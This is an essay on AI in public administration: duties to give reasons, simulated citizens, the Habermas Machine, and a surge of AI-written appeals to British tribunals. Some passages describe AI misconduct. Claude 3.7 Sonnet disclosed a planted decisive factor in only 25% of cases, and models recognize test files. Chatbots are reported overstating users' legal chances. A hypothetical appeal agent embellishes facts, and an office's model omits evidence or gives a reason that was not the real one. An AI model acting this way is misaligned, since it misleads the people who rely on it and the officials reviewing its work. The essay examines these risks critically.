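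Legal duties to give reasons serve a purpose even if officials often don't know their own reasons. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, for instance, obliges the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions. Finding out what an official was thinking is only part of the purpose. Stated reasons also help the person who lost decide whether to appeal and what to argue, and they let a court check that the reason is lawful and supported by the evidence. While writing them, the official may also discover that the case for refusal doesn't hold up.

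Courts sometimes ask whether the stated reason for a decision is the real one. The Trump administration said that adding a citizenship question to the census would help enforce voting rights. In 2019 the US Supreme Court stopped it from adding the question on those grounds, because the evidence showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question first and looked for a reason afterward. An older American rule, from the *Chenery* case of 1943, holds agencies to the grounds they gave when they made a decision. Their lawyers cannot defend the decision in court on other grounds, though the agency may decide again on new ones.

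This rule matters more once a language model writes the letters. An official who has to invent a new reason each time the old one fails will eventually run out of time or nerve, but a model can produce a plausible new one in seconds. Suppose the office stops the woman's benefit because she was away too long, and she proves that she was nursing her mother. The office could then cite the missed appointment in its next letter and the water bill in the one after that. Every letter would satisfy a duty to give reasons, and she would never win. The duty protects her only if the office has to reverse the decision when its stated reason fails, or at least has to list all its reasons at the start.

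### What would defeat the bypass claim

Any office, with or without AI, has to hear the woman before it stops her payments. An office with an AI administrator would also have to show that its decisions depend only on relevant reasons. It could take 1,000 refusals, add to each a document that should reverse it, such as the hospital's letter, and count how many the AI administrator reverses. A panel of experienced officials would judge the same files to set the standard. The office could also change only the surname, or only the tone of the letter, and check whether the decision stays the same.

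The written reasons need a separate test. Suppose the office plants a caseworker's remark ("seemed evasive") in another 1,000 files, and the remark turns 80 approvals into refusals. If the letters mention it in 20 of those 80 cases, the disclosure rate is 25%, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The other 60 claimants would be arguing against the wrong reason. In a stricter test, a reader sees only the stated reasons and predicts what the system will do when a fact in the file changes. If the reader is usually right, the stated reasons can be treated as the real ones for practical purposes, whatever the network is doing inside. The office should run both tests on copies of real files, mixed in with ordinary work, because models recognize artificial files.

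The office has to show what the system leaves out, so it should record when the model could not open a document or objected to the task. It should also check that conversations with the assistant don't discourage people from pursuing valid claims. It could randomly assign some claimants a plain form instead of the assistant, then compare how many people with good cases in each group appeal.

Finally, what the system writes has to bind a named official or the office itself, so that the office's decision is overturned if the reason given for it fails. That meets Fenoglio's point about accountability and comes as close to Rouvroy's standard as a large office can. Rouvroy, who defends the trial, might still object that a claimant ought to appear before another person. But an AI administrator that passed these tests would bypass people less than many offices do now. No government has yet published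 results of this kind for a system it uses.

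## Simulated citizens and AI-mediated deliberation

A benefits office can ask a claimant for her reasons before it decides, but a town council that wants to close its high street to cars may hear from only 400 or so of the 50,000 people the closure would affect. Language models could help the council in two different ways. A simulated citizen predicts what a person would say without anyone asking her. An AI mediator takes what people actually say they think and looks for a position they share.

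### What "85% as accurate" means

The best-known simulated citizens are based on interviews. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also took a personality test and played games for real money. To build each person's agent, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. They then compared the agent's answers with the person's.

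People don't always give the same answers twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. In the study's best-known result, the agents reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadian adults would judge their country's national AI strategy, cites this figure among the precedents for its method.

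The 85% ratio is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers, not the share of answers the agents got right. In a 2026 revision, which uses a newer model, the interview agents matched the person's answer 69.4% of the time and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, a ratio of 87%. Always giving the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, or 75% on the same scale. The interviews therefore closed about half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised accuracy to 72.8%, closing two-thirds of the gap. Agents that had only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 60.4%, barely above the baseline.

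The interviews helped the agents predict people's attitudes but not their choices about money. In the games, no prompted agent did better than simply predicting the sample's average, and the agents favored the highest-earning options more than people did. Park and colleagues say that their findings do not establish that simulations can or should replace human answers. Three of them have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind.

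### Telling one person from another

Suppose a council wants to use an AI agent to learn what Nadia, a bakery owner, thinks. Her agent would need to answer differently from the butcher's agent wherever she and the butcher disagree. A model built to answer as one person is called a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every such twin as a "lossy representation" because no set of answers captures a whole person.

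Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured how much is lost when a simulation answers for a person. Each digital twin drew on one person's answers to more than 500 questions. People and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Accuracy depended on how close an answer came to the person's on the response scale. The average twin was 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for a model given only the person's demographics, 73.4% for a model given no information about the person, and 62.9% for random answers.

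A twin can score well on this measure even if it contains little information about the person it simulates. If three people answer 4, 5 and 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 and their twins all answer 5, the twins are 89% accurate, but their answers don't show any difference between the three people. Peng and colleagues therefore also checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

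Later results are better. Park and colleagues tested their revised agents for the same faults, and agents with both interview and survey data matched the real person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time. Agents with only demographic data resembled the generic simulation more than the person. However, the General Social Survey covers long-standing attitudes, while Peng and colleagues asked people new questions. A council consulting on a new plan is closer to the second situation.

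Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews. On questions held back from its training, the system assigned about 4.5 in every 100 answers to the wrong option, a small but real improvement on a conventional statistical model (5.1) and the national figures (5.6).

### Twins that vote

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which each citizen would have a digital twin that predicts how she would vote on each bill before parliament. In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo says that she could correct the twin, choose a different algorithm for it, or withdraw her data at any time. He wants unofficial, non-binding experiments, and he hopes that a "congress of avatars" would start conversations rather than end them. He bases his argument on people's limited attention.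 Madrid lets residents propose and vote on how to spend about €30 million, yet only a few proposals ever get more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo concludes that people lack the time, rather than the means, to vote on more things.

He and two colleagues tested part of the idea on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*). In an online experiment, 267 volunteers had seen pairs of proposals and picked one from each pair. The pairs came from a list of 67 proposals in the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained language models on data from half of the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

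The models also mostly did better than a rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's, which counts against the foreclosure claim. Parties bundle their proposals, so a voter who likes half of each program has no party that matches her views, and a twin could record what she wants item by item. But she still could not choose a proposal missing from the list of 67. The models, which are now old, were more accurate for liberals and graduates, and some changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places. Gudiño-Rosero considers such models unready for full use.

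The platform Habermolt has since given real users agents like these (Low, Duys and colleagues, *Habermolt*, 2026). An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and then joins online debates without her, where it writes an opinion in her name and ranks the statements that the group might adopt. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Opinions varied more when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic.

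Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email invites them to. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, 8 ever revised one. The repeated phrase makes it more likely that most of the others never looked than that they were satisfied. Hidalgo's safeguard has the same weakness, since it relies on people checking their twins and he proposed twins because people have no attention to spare.

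### Why a correct prediction is not an answer

Suppose that Nadia's simulated twin is perfect. It predicts that she opposes closing the high street, and she would say so if the council rang her. The twin is the statistical double that Rouvroy and Berns described, with the added ability to give her reasons in her own style, but the council still has not asked her.

Nadia first loses the chance to change her mind. According to *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), theories of deliberative democracy agree that people should be willing to reconsider and, if necessary, change their views. At a meeting she might learn that vans could still deliver before ten, or hear from a neighbor whose son has asthma, and end up voting for the plan. Low and colleagues admit that Habermolt offloads most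 of this rethinking to the agents.

A defender can reply that a better model could also simulate the meeting and predict how Nadia's view would change. If the prediction were right, the council would have the correct tally. But Nadia, having heard none of the arguments, would still oppose the plan, and the council would be defending the street closure by citing consent she never gave.

Besides informing the council, an answer commits the person who gives it, lets her attach conditions, and lets other people argue with her. People already treat predicting an answer differently from getting one. A man who is certain that his girlfriend would marry him still has to propose, and an exit poll may call an election correctly, but nobody takes office until officials have counted the votes.

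A council that acts on predictions alone also practices pre-emption, so it would never learn whether the twin was right. Some views may also not exist until a person has to give them, in which case no model could look them up beforehand. Park's participants changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks. Part of that is carelessness, but part may be people who had not yet made up their minds.

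The bypass claim therefore holds against even accurate simulated citizens if the council uses them instead of asking people about a matter on which they should have a say. It has little force if the council only tests a leaflet's wording on them. If Nadia appoints a twin herself and can overrule it before the vote counts, the arrangement is more like a proxy vote, and the main worry is whether she ever checks what it does.

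### Polls and the people who never reply

Ordinary polls also use a thousand people to represent millions, and few people feel bypassed when a pollster calls someone else. Consultations are less representative, since they mostly attract people with spare time and strong views. A simulation might represent those who don't take part.

Suppose 360 of the council's 400 replies come from homeowners and 40 from renters, although half of the town rents. If 85% of the homeowners and 35% of the renters object to the plan, 80% of the replies are against it. Weighting each group by its share of the town lowers this to 60%. Statisticians have made such corrections for decades without language models, but 40 renters is a very small sample, and a model might help there. In the Brazilian data, a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in how the whole group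 rated the proposals. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75%.

This defense is good for estimates of this kind but much weaker for the people it is supposed to help. The most accurate agents need long interviews or surveys, and Park's participants received $60 for their interviews and the first round of questionnaires. Someone who never answers the council's letters is unlikely to agree to a two-hour interview about her life, and if she did, the council would already have reached her. For most silent residents the council would have only demographics, and agents built on those did little better than always guessing the most common answer.

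Pollsters can also estimate a poll's error from the sample itself, whereas nobody can tell how wrong a simulation is without asking real people. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer from all their twins was about as far from the truth as the average from ten real people. On a new question, then, the council might do as well by phoning ten residents at random, and one of them might raise a problem nobody had thought to ask about, such as the last bus leaving at six. Simulated renters would be more useful before the phone calls. If their answers seem to differ sharply from the replies already received, the council would know to seek out real renters.

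### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

In October 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a study in Science of a mediator they call the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people reach understanding by exchanging reasons. It works with small groups of up to five people, who never talk to each other directly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, set out the procedure:

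1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and gives reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32, from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a program combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election.
4. The members see the drafts that did best and rank them themselves.
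5. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the winner and the critiques. The members rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. The third step is a small simulation of citizens, because the system predicts how Nadia would vote on drafts she will never read. When the researchers tested the parts separately, this simulated election contributed most to how well people liked the statements. Nadia then votes and objects for herself, so the prediction helps with asking her but does not replace it. If the prediction is wrong, she misses a good draft but still has her say.

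About 5,700 people in the UK took part, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, a report of a talk by the researchers. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of people playing the mediator. That is only modestly more than half, but the AI produced its statements in seconds, while the people took minutes. Groups were less divided after the process, and members approved of the revised statements more than the first ones. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight than that.

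The same team had recruited its earlier participants through an online research platform, where people over 65 were scarce. It then repeated the study with a demographically representative British sample and got similar results, including shifts in the same direction across groups on certain topics. Other support is less direct. On a Stanford platform, participants rated discussions with an AI moderator as highly as those with a human one, but the AI managed a live conversation rather than writing a joint statement.

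### Who chose the question

The bypass claim mostly fails against a mediator of this kind. Nadia gives her reasons, can object to how the machine represents them, and has a vote. The remaining complaint is that she gives her reasons to a machine. A post on Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never meet may not build trust or empathy, but add that some may speak more freely without an audience. The machine also cannot include the opinions of people who stay away, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already skeptical of AI.

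The foreclosure claim holds up better. In the experiments the researchers supplied the questions, and a council would supply its own. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes in its sample description of the machine that it does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If the council asks whether to close the high street, Nadia can write that the real problem is that the last bus leaves at six. The drafts may mention this, but nobody has asked the other four members about buses, and the system will favor a statement about the street that all five can accept.

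People sometimes change the question they are asked. Tessler and colleagues recall that in the early 2000s American hospitals allocated kidneys by a formula based on waiting time and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. Patients and others objected that this was unfair to the elderly and overlooked medical urgency. After 20 years and many rounds of consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors. A mediator that could handle thousands of opinions might have shortened the process, but only if the organizers had let people criticize the formula's aims as well as its settings.

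Other critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation structured toward consensus, and Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that such technology reinforces depoliticization. Habermolt provides some evidence for this worry. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a joint statement and had two language models judge the results. The method whose statements best represented the users scored only 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9, but under one of the two judges its statements represented users much less well. The test covered only ten debates, and the users did not do the judging. The pattern is still plausible, because people can agree more easily on "We want a safe and lively high street" than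 on a statement that names the hours, the streets and who will pay.

As a partial answer, Tessler and colleagues suggest that the machine could be set to report where a group agrees and where it disagrees, and leave the disagreements to a vote. That would suit a council better, since shopkeepers and cyclists may understand each other and still want different things.

They also suggest a way to include far more people. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the results. The seating would matter a great deal. Suppose 100 residents use wheelchairs and one sits at each table. If the machine drops any point that only one member raises, theirs will be gone after the first round. If the same 100 people fill ten tables, their point will come up at all ten. Residents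 could read the statements from every round, so they could at least find out where their point disappeared.

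## AI-written complaints and appeals to the state

Residents can use language models to challenge a council's decisions, just as the council can use them to gather residents' views. Someone whose housing benefit has stopped can show a chatbot the letter, ask whether the decision is lawful, and within minutes have an appeal that cites the regulations. When Morozov, Rouvroy and Berns wrote in 2013, they had no reason to consider citizens using machines on their own behalf.

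### What the official figures show

The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) has the most detailed figures, which cover Britain's tribunals, the courts that settle disputes over benefits, jobs and school support. Ombudsmen such as the European Ombudsman and the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales, who investigate complaints about public bodies, also report steep rises in the number they receive.

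| What people filed | Period | Number | Rise on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security and child support appeals | April to June 2026 | 46,000 | 55% |
| Employment claims by individuals | Year to March 2026 | 50,000 | 39% |
| Appeals over support for children with special needs | Year to March 2026 | 29,000 | 23% |
| Complaints to the European Ombudsman | 2025 | 3,490 | 54% |
| Complaints to the Welsh ombudsman | Year to March 2026 | 4,507 | 27% |

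These figures count filings, and nobody records which ones a chatbot wrote. The ministry does not attribute its increases to AI. Complaints to the Welsh ombudsman have tripled in 20 years, so the trend is much older than ChatGPT. The European Ombudsman attributes part of its increase to chatbots suggesting the office to people who ask for help with the EU administration, not to chatbots writing complaints. Its extra 1,226 complaints led to only 77 more inquiries. Chatbots may be sending some people to the wrong place, or the office may not have the staff to investigate more cases.

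Irish Legal News' *Britain* quotes minutes from March 2026 in which the judges who run the employment tribunals say AI is probably behind more complex claims and inflated demands for compensation. The clearest case is interim relief, an emergency order that can keep a dismissed worker on full pay until the full hearing. Workers must apply within seven days and show that they are almost certain to win, and most applications fail. According to the Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026), there used to be perhaps 20 applications a year in Great Britain, and now most offices receive about that many a month. Ten such offices would receive 2,400 a year, which would take up 7,200 hours of judges' time at the standard three hours each.

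Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer quoted in Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*, replies that the tribunals were short of resources long before generative AI. The Ministry of Justice figures support her. The tribunals closed 26,000 individual claims in the year to March 2026. If new claims had stayed at the previous year's level of about 36,000, the backlog would still have grown by about 10,000. It actually grew by about 23,000. The judges would add that long AI-written claims are one reason the tribunals now close fewer cases.

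### Eighty-four surges

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, August 2026) introduced the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that substantially strains the service. The paper's definition of an agent includes an ordinary chatbot that can search the web.

A language model searched for affected services in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from tax to freedom of information, and found 2,288 candidates. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that blamed AI for the change. A person checked each case, and 84 in 11 countries passed. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of them.

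Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. In 87%, the cause was text that AI had made easy to produce and that people then submitted by hand. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. A few cases involved bad faith, such as AI-generated medical certificates for disability benefit in Brazil.

Schmitz and colleagues say that their method cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. They argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news, so their mistakes may not be independent, and those in overloaded offices may prefer to blame chatbots rather than their own decisions. The study is good evidence that officials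 in many countries believe they are being flooded, but weaker evidence that they are right. It also found that the strain so far has been moderate.

### Paperwork that keeps people quiet

Public administration researchers divide the burden of dealing with the state into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. The woman with the sick mother faces all three if she appeals. She has to find out that the rules allow some weeks away, get the hospital letter and write her appeal by a deadline, all while an official suspects her of fraud. Schmitz and colleagues match each cost to something AI can do, such as explaining the rules, filling in the forms or chasing a reply for her.

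The difficulty of applying for benefits stops people from getting money they are entitled to. In an experiment in Pennsylvania, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied about 30,000 older people who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Within nine months, 6% of those left alone had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent a letter saying they probably qualified and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. A person gave this help by phone, but a chatbot can do much of the same work. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found that when offices that helped people apply for US disability benefits closed, the number of recipients nearby fell by 16%, and people with little education were among the hardest hit.

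Some governments rely on this effect. Schmitz and colleagues report that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so it assumes that some people will not claim. Freedman (2026) writes in *Drowning in slop* that states often make their processes difficult on purpose to ration demand.

This counts against the bypass claim. The woman was always formally allowed to give her reasons, but if she couldn't write an appeal, the office decided without them, as Rotterdam did with its score, and it needed no algorithm to do so. A chatbot that turns "I was looking after Mum" into an appeal under the right rule gives her the chance to answer, which is part of what Rouvroy wanted from due process.

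From April to June 2026, claimants won 60% of the social security cases decided at a hearing, and 67% of those about Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit. We can't yet judge AI-written appeals from these figures, because the average case took 37 weeks to finish and most of these probably began before the surge. If the success rate holds as the newer cases are decided, the extra appellants will have been people with good cases who previously wouldn't have appealed, but a sharp fall will mean that chatbots have been encouraging weak appeals.

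There is some reason to expect the second result in employment disputes. The Economist's *The rise of vibe lawyering* reports that chatbots often urge people to sue, advise against settling and overstate their chances. It also cites a study of Americans who represent themselves in court, which found that the number of documents filed in a case's first 180 days is 158% higher than before AI. One health service employee used the chatbot Grok to write a 282-page complaint containing 67 grievances, probably including some the employee had not wanted to raise.

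### The Economist and Farrell

The Economist's *How AI is breaking the British state* accepts that poor people may now use their rights as well as the middle classes do. But it warns that 20th-century governments granted those rights on the assumption that few people would have the time or money to pursue them to the end. If everyone pursues them, it argues, the state seizes up and everyone loses, a tragedy of the commons.

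Interim relief hearings delay other hearings, and lawyers say some employment claims may not be heard until 2030. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘National disgrace’* (2026) found that long waits make exhausted workers more likely to drop a claim or accept a poor settlement. AI makes it easier for these workers to file a claim, but the delays can stop them from seeing it through.

Henry Farrell objects less to the leader's account of the problem than to its solution. As quoted in Farrell's *The downside of robot solutionism* (2026), the leader calls on governments to prune procedural rights, stop creating entitlements that invite AI-written claims, and rebuild the state around AI. An AI planning system could decide for itself whether a housing development meets the code, and a welfare system could devise personalized interventions instead of processing claims. Farrell compares this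 to an Alan Moore comic in which a consultant ends a planet's crime wave with robot police, then has to supply robot criminals to keep the police busy. He argues that people who lose one way of objecting will look for another. He also quotes a 2024 report on American health insurance that shows how this can begin. Doctors were using chatbots to write to insurers that had refused treatments, and one doctor expected the insurers to automate their refusals: "Their A.I. will deny our A.I., and we'll go back and forth."

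Farrell is right that automating one side of a dispute gives the other side a reason to automate too. The analogy with insurers fits benefits less well, because an insurer profits from refusing a claim, while a welfare office is supposed to pay whoever qualifies. An office that used AI to find people it owed money would have far fewer disputes. The personalized interventions are more troubling, because if the woman makes no claim, there may be no decision for her to appeal, and the system would act on her profile alone. The Economist's remedy for too many people giving reasons would then be the kind of system Rouvroy and Berns describe.

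### One AI appeals and another decides

Machines could take over both sides of the appeals process without anyone planning it. *When AI meets weaponized incompetence* (Beckett, 2026) describes building an agent to file requests for EU documents, and then the appeals, because the European Commission often ignores requests for months and the procedure wears people down. Officials who receive thousands of such appeals will want a model to summarize them, then sort them, then draft replies. Once claimants know this, their agents will write for the model that reads the appeal. Officials will sign the replies and may have time for little else.

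Whether anyone has heard the woman then depends on both her agent and the office's model. Suppose she tells her agent that she spent most of the spring at her mother's, and the agent writes that she was her mother's sole carer, because that makes a stronger case. She signs without reading closely. If her sister had been helping, the office now has a false statement signed by the woman. The office's model may reduce a 40-page appeal to three lines and leave out the hospital letter, or give a reason for refusing her that was not the actual reason.

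The exchange can also go well. The claimant can correct the AI's draft, the office's model can classify her absence as one the rules allow, and her benefit can restart the same afternoon. Her reason changed the result, even though no official read it. People with money have long paid lawyers to put their reasons into legal language, and few would say that a client with a good lawyer has gone unheard. By the tests for an AI administrator, this would be a better hearing than a form letter from a tired official.

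An official who reads 40 appeals in a month from people who were nursing their parents may start to think that the absence rule is wrong and tell someone. If two models settle the same 40 cases one at a time, each correctly under the rule, nobody will notice the pattern. Every claimant would have been answered, which defeats the bypass claim, but the rule would be less likely to be disputed than before, as the foreclosure claim predicts.

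### What governments can do

| Response | What it changes | Main drawback | Treats complaints as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fewer people file | Deters poor people with good cases | A volume problem |
| Page, word and time limits | Each case takes less time | Does not reduce the number of cases | A volume problem |
| Automated triage | Staff handle more cases | May hide patterns from officials | Either, depending on what it records |
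| Simpler rules and forms | Fewer people need to argue | Takes years and often new laws | Evidence about policy |
| Fewer wrong decisions | Fewer people have a reason to appeal | Costs money before it saves any | Evidence about policy |

Fees are a quick way to limit claims, and Britain has tried them. From 2013 an employee had to pay up to £1,200 to take a claim through an employment tribunal, and claims fell by about two-thirds. If the fees had mostly put off people with hopeless cases, the share of successful claims should have risen, but it did not. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented access to justice. Immigration appeals still carry a fee, and from January to March 2026, 19% of the cases the immigration tribunal closed ended because the fee was not paid, up from 6% a year earlier. The figures don't show how many of those appeals would have succeeded.

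Limits do less harm. The employment tribunals do not object in principle to AI, but they now restrict the length of files and statements, and a judge who receives too much will ask each side for its most important documents. This may help an honest claimant, since strong cases are usually easy to explain, according to the tribunals' guidance. A limit on how many requests a person may send is cruder, because it would stop both someone who files 300 requests out of spite and someone whom the same office has wronged four times.

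Schmitz and colleagues found that governments flooded with AI-written submissions adopted AI tools of their own in 21 of 84 cases, added friction such as fees or blocks in 14, and made small changes to the design of the service in 13. They think friction would usually work, and they expect governments to use it in a crisis because no other measure is fast enough. But friction is hardest on the people who have only recently become able to complain or appeal with AI's help.

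Getting decisions right the first time is slower but addresses the cause. The social security tribunal decided about 20,000 cases at hearings from April to June 2026 and reversed about 12,000 decisions. If the department had settled half of those earlier, the tribunal would have needed 6,000 fewer hearings, a cut of nearly a third. Not every reversal means that an official made a mistake, because claimants often bring new evidence or explain themselves better in person. That is a reason for the department to phone claimants like the woman with the water bill before stopping their benefits, instead of leaving the questions to a judge nine months later.

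Complaints can also show which rules need changing. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025 to 2026* treats record demand as a sign that public services are letting people down. Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, note that more cases can mean better access to justice, though a rapid rise can damage the quality of justice. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by the civic technology charity mySociety, suggests using each person's complaint to fix the problem for the next person. It does not extend this to contests such as planning disputes, where one side wins only if the other loses and cheaper objections only raise everyone's costs.

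It also warns against treating volume as a measure of how strongly people feel. That warning matters more now that a chatbot can suggest the same ground of appeal to thousands of people who had never thought of it. A safer measure is the number of decisions that tribunals reverse under each rule. If 900 people appeal over the absence rule and 600 of them win, the department has a problem with the rule or with the way its staff apply it, whoever wrote the letters. England's pupils discovered on a single morning in 2020 that they shared a grievance, but people who appeal through private chatbots have no similar moment when they find this out. If the department published the number of successful appeals, tenants' groups could take it to parliament.
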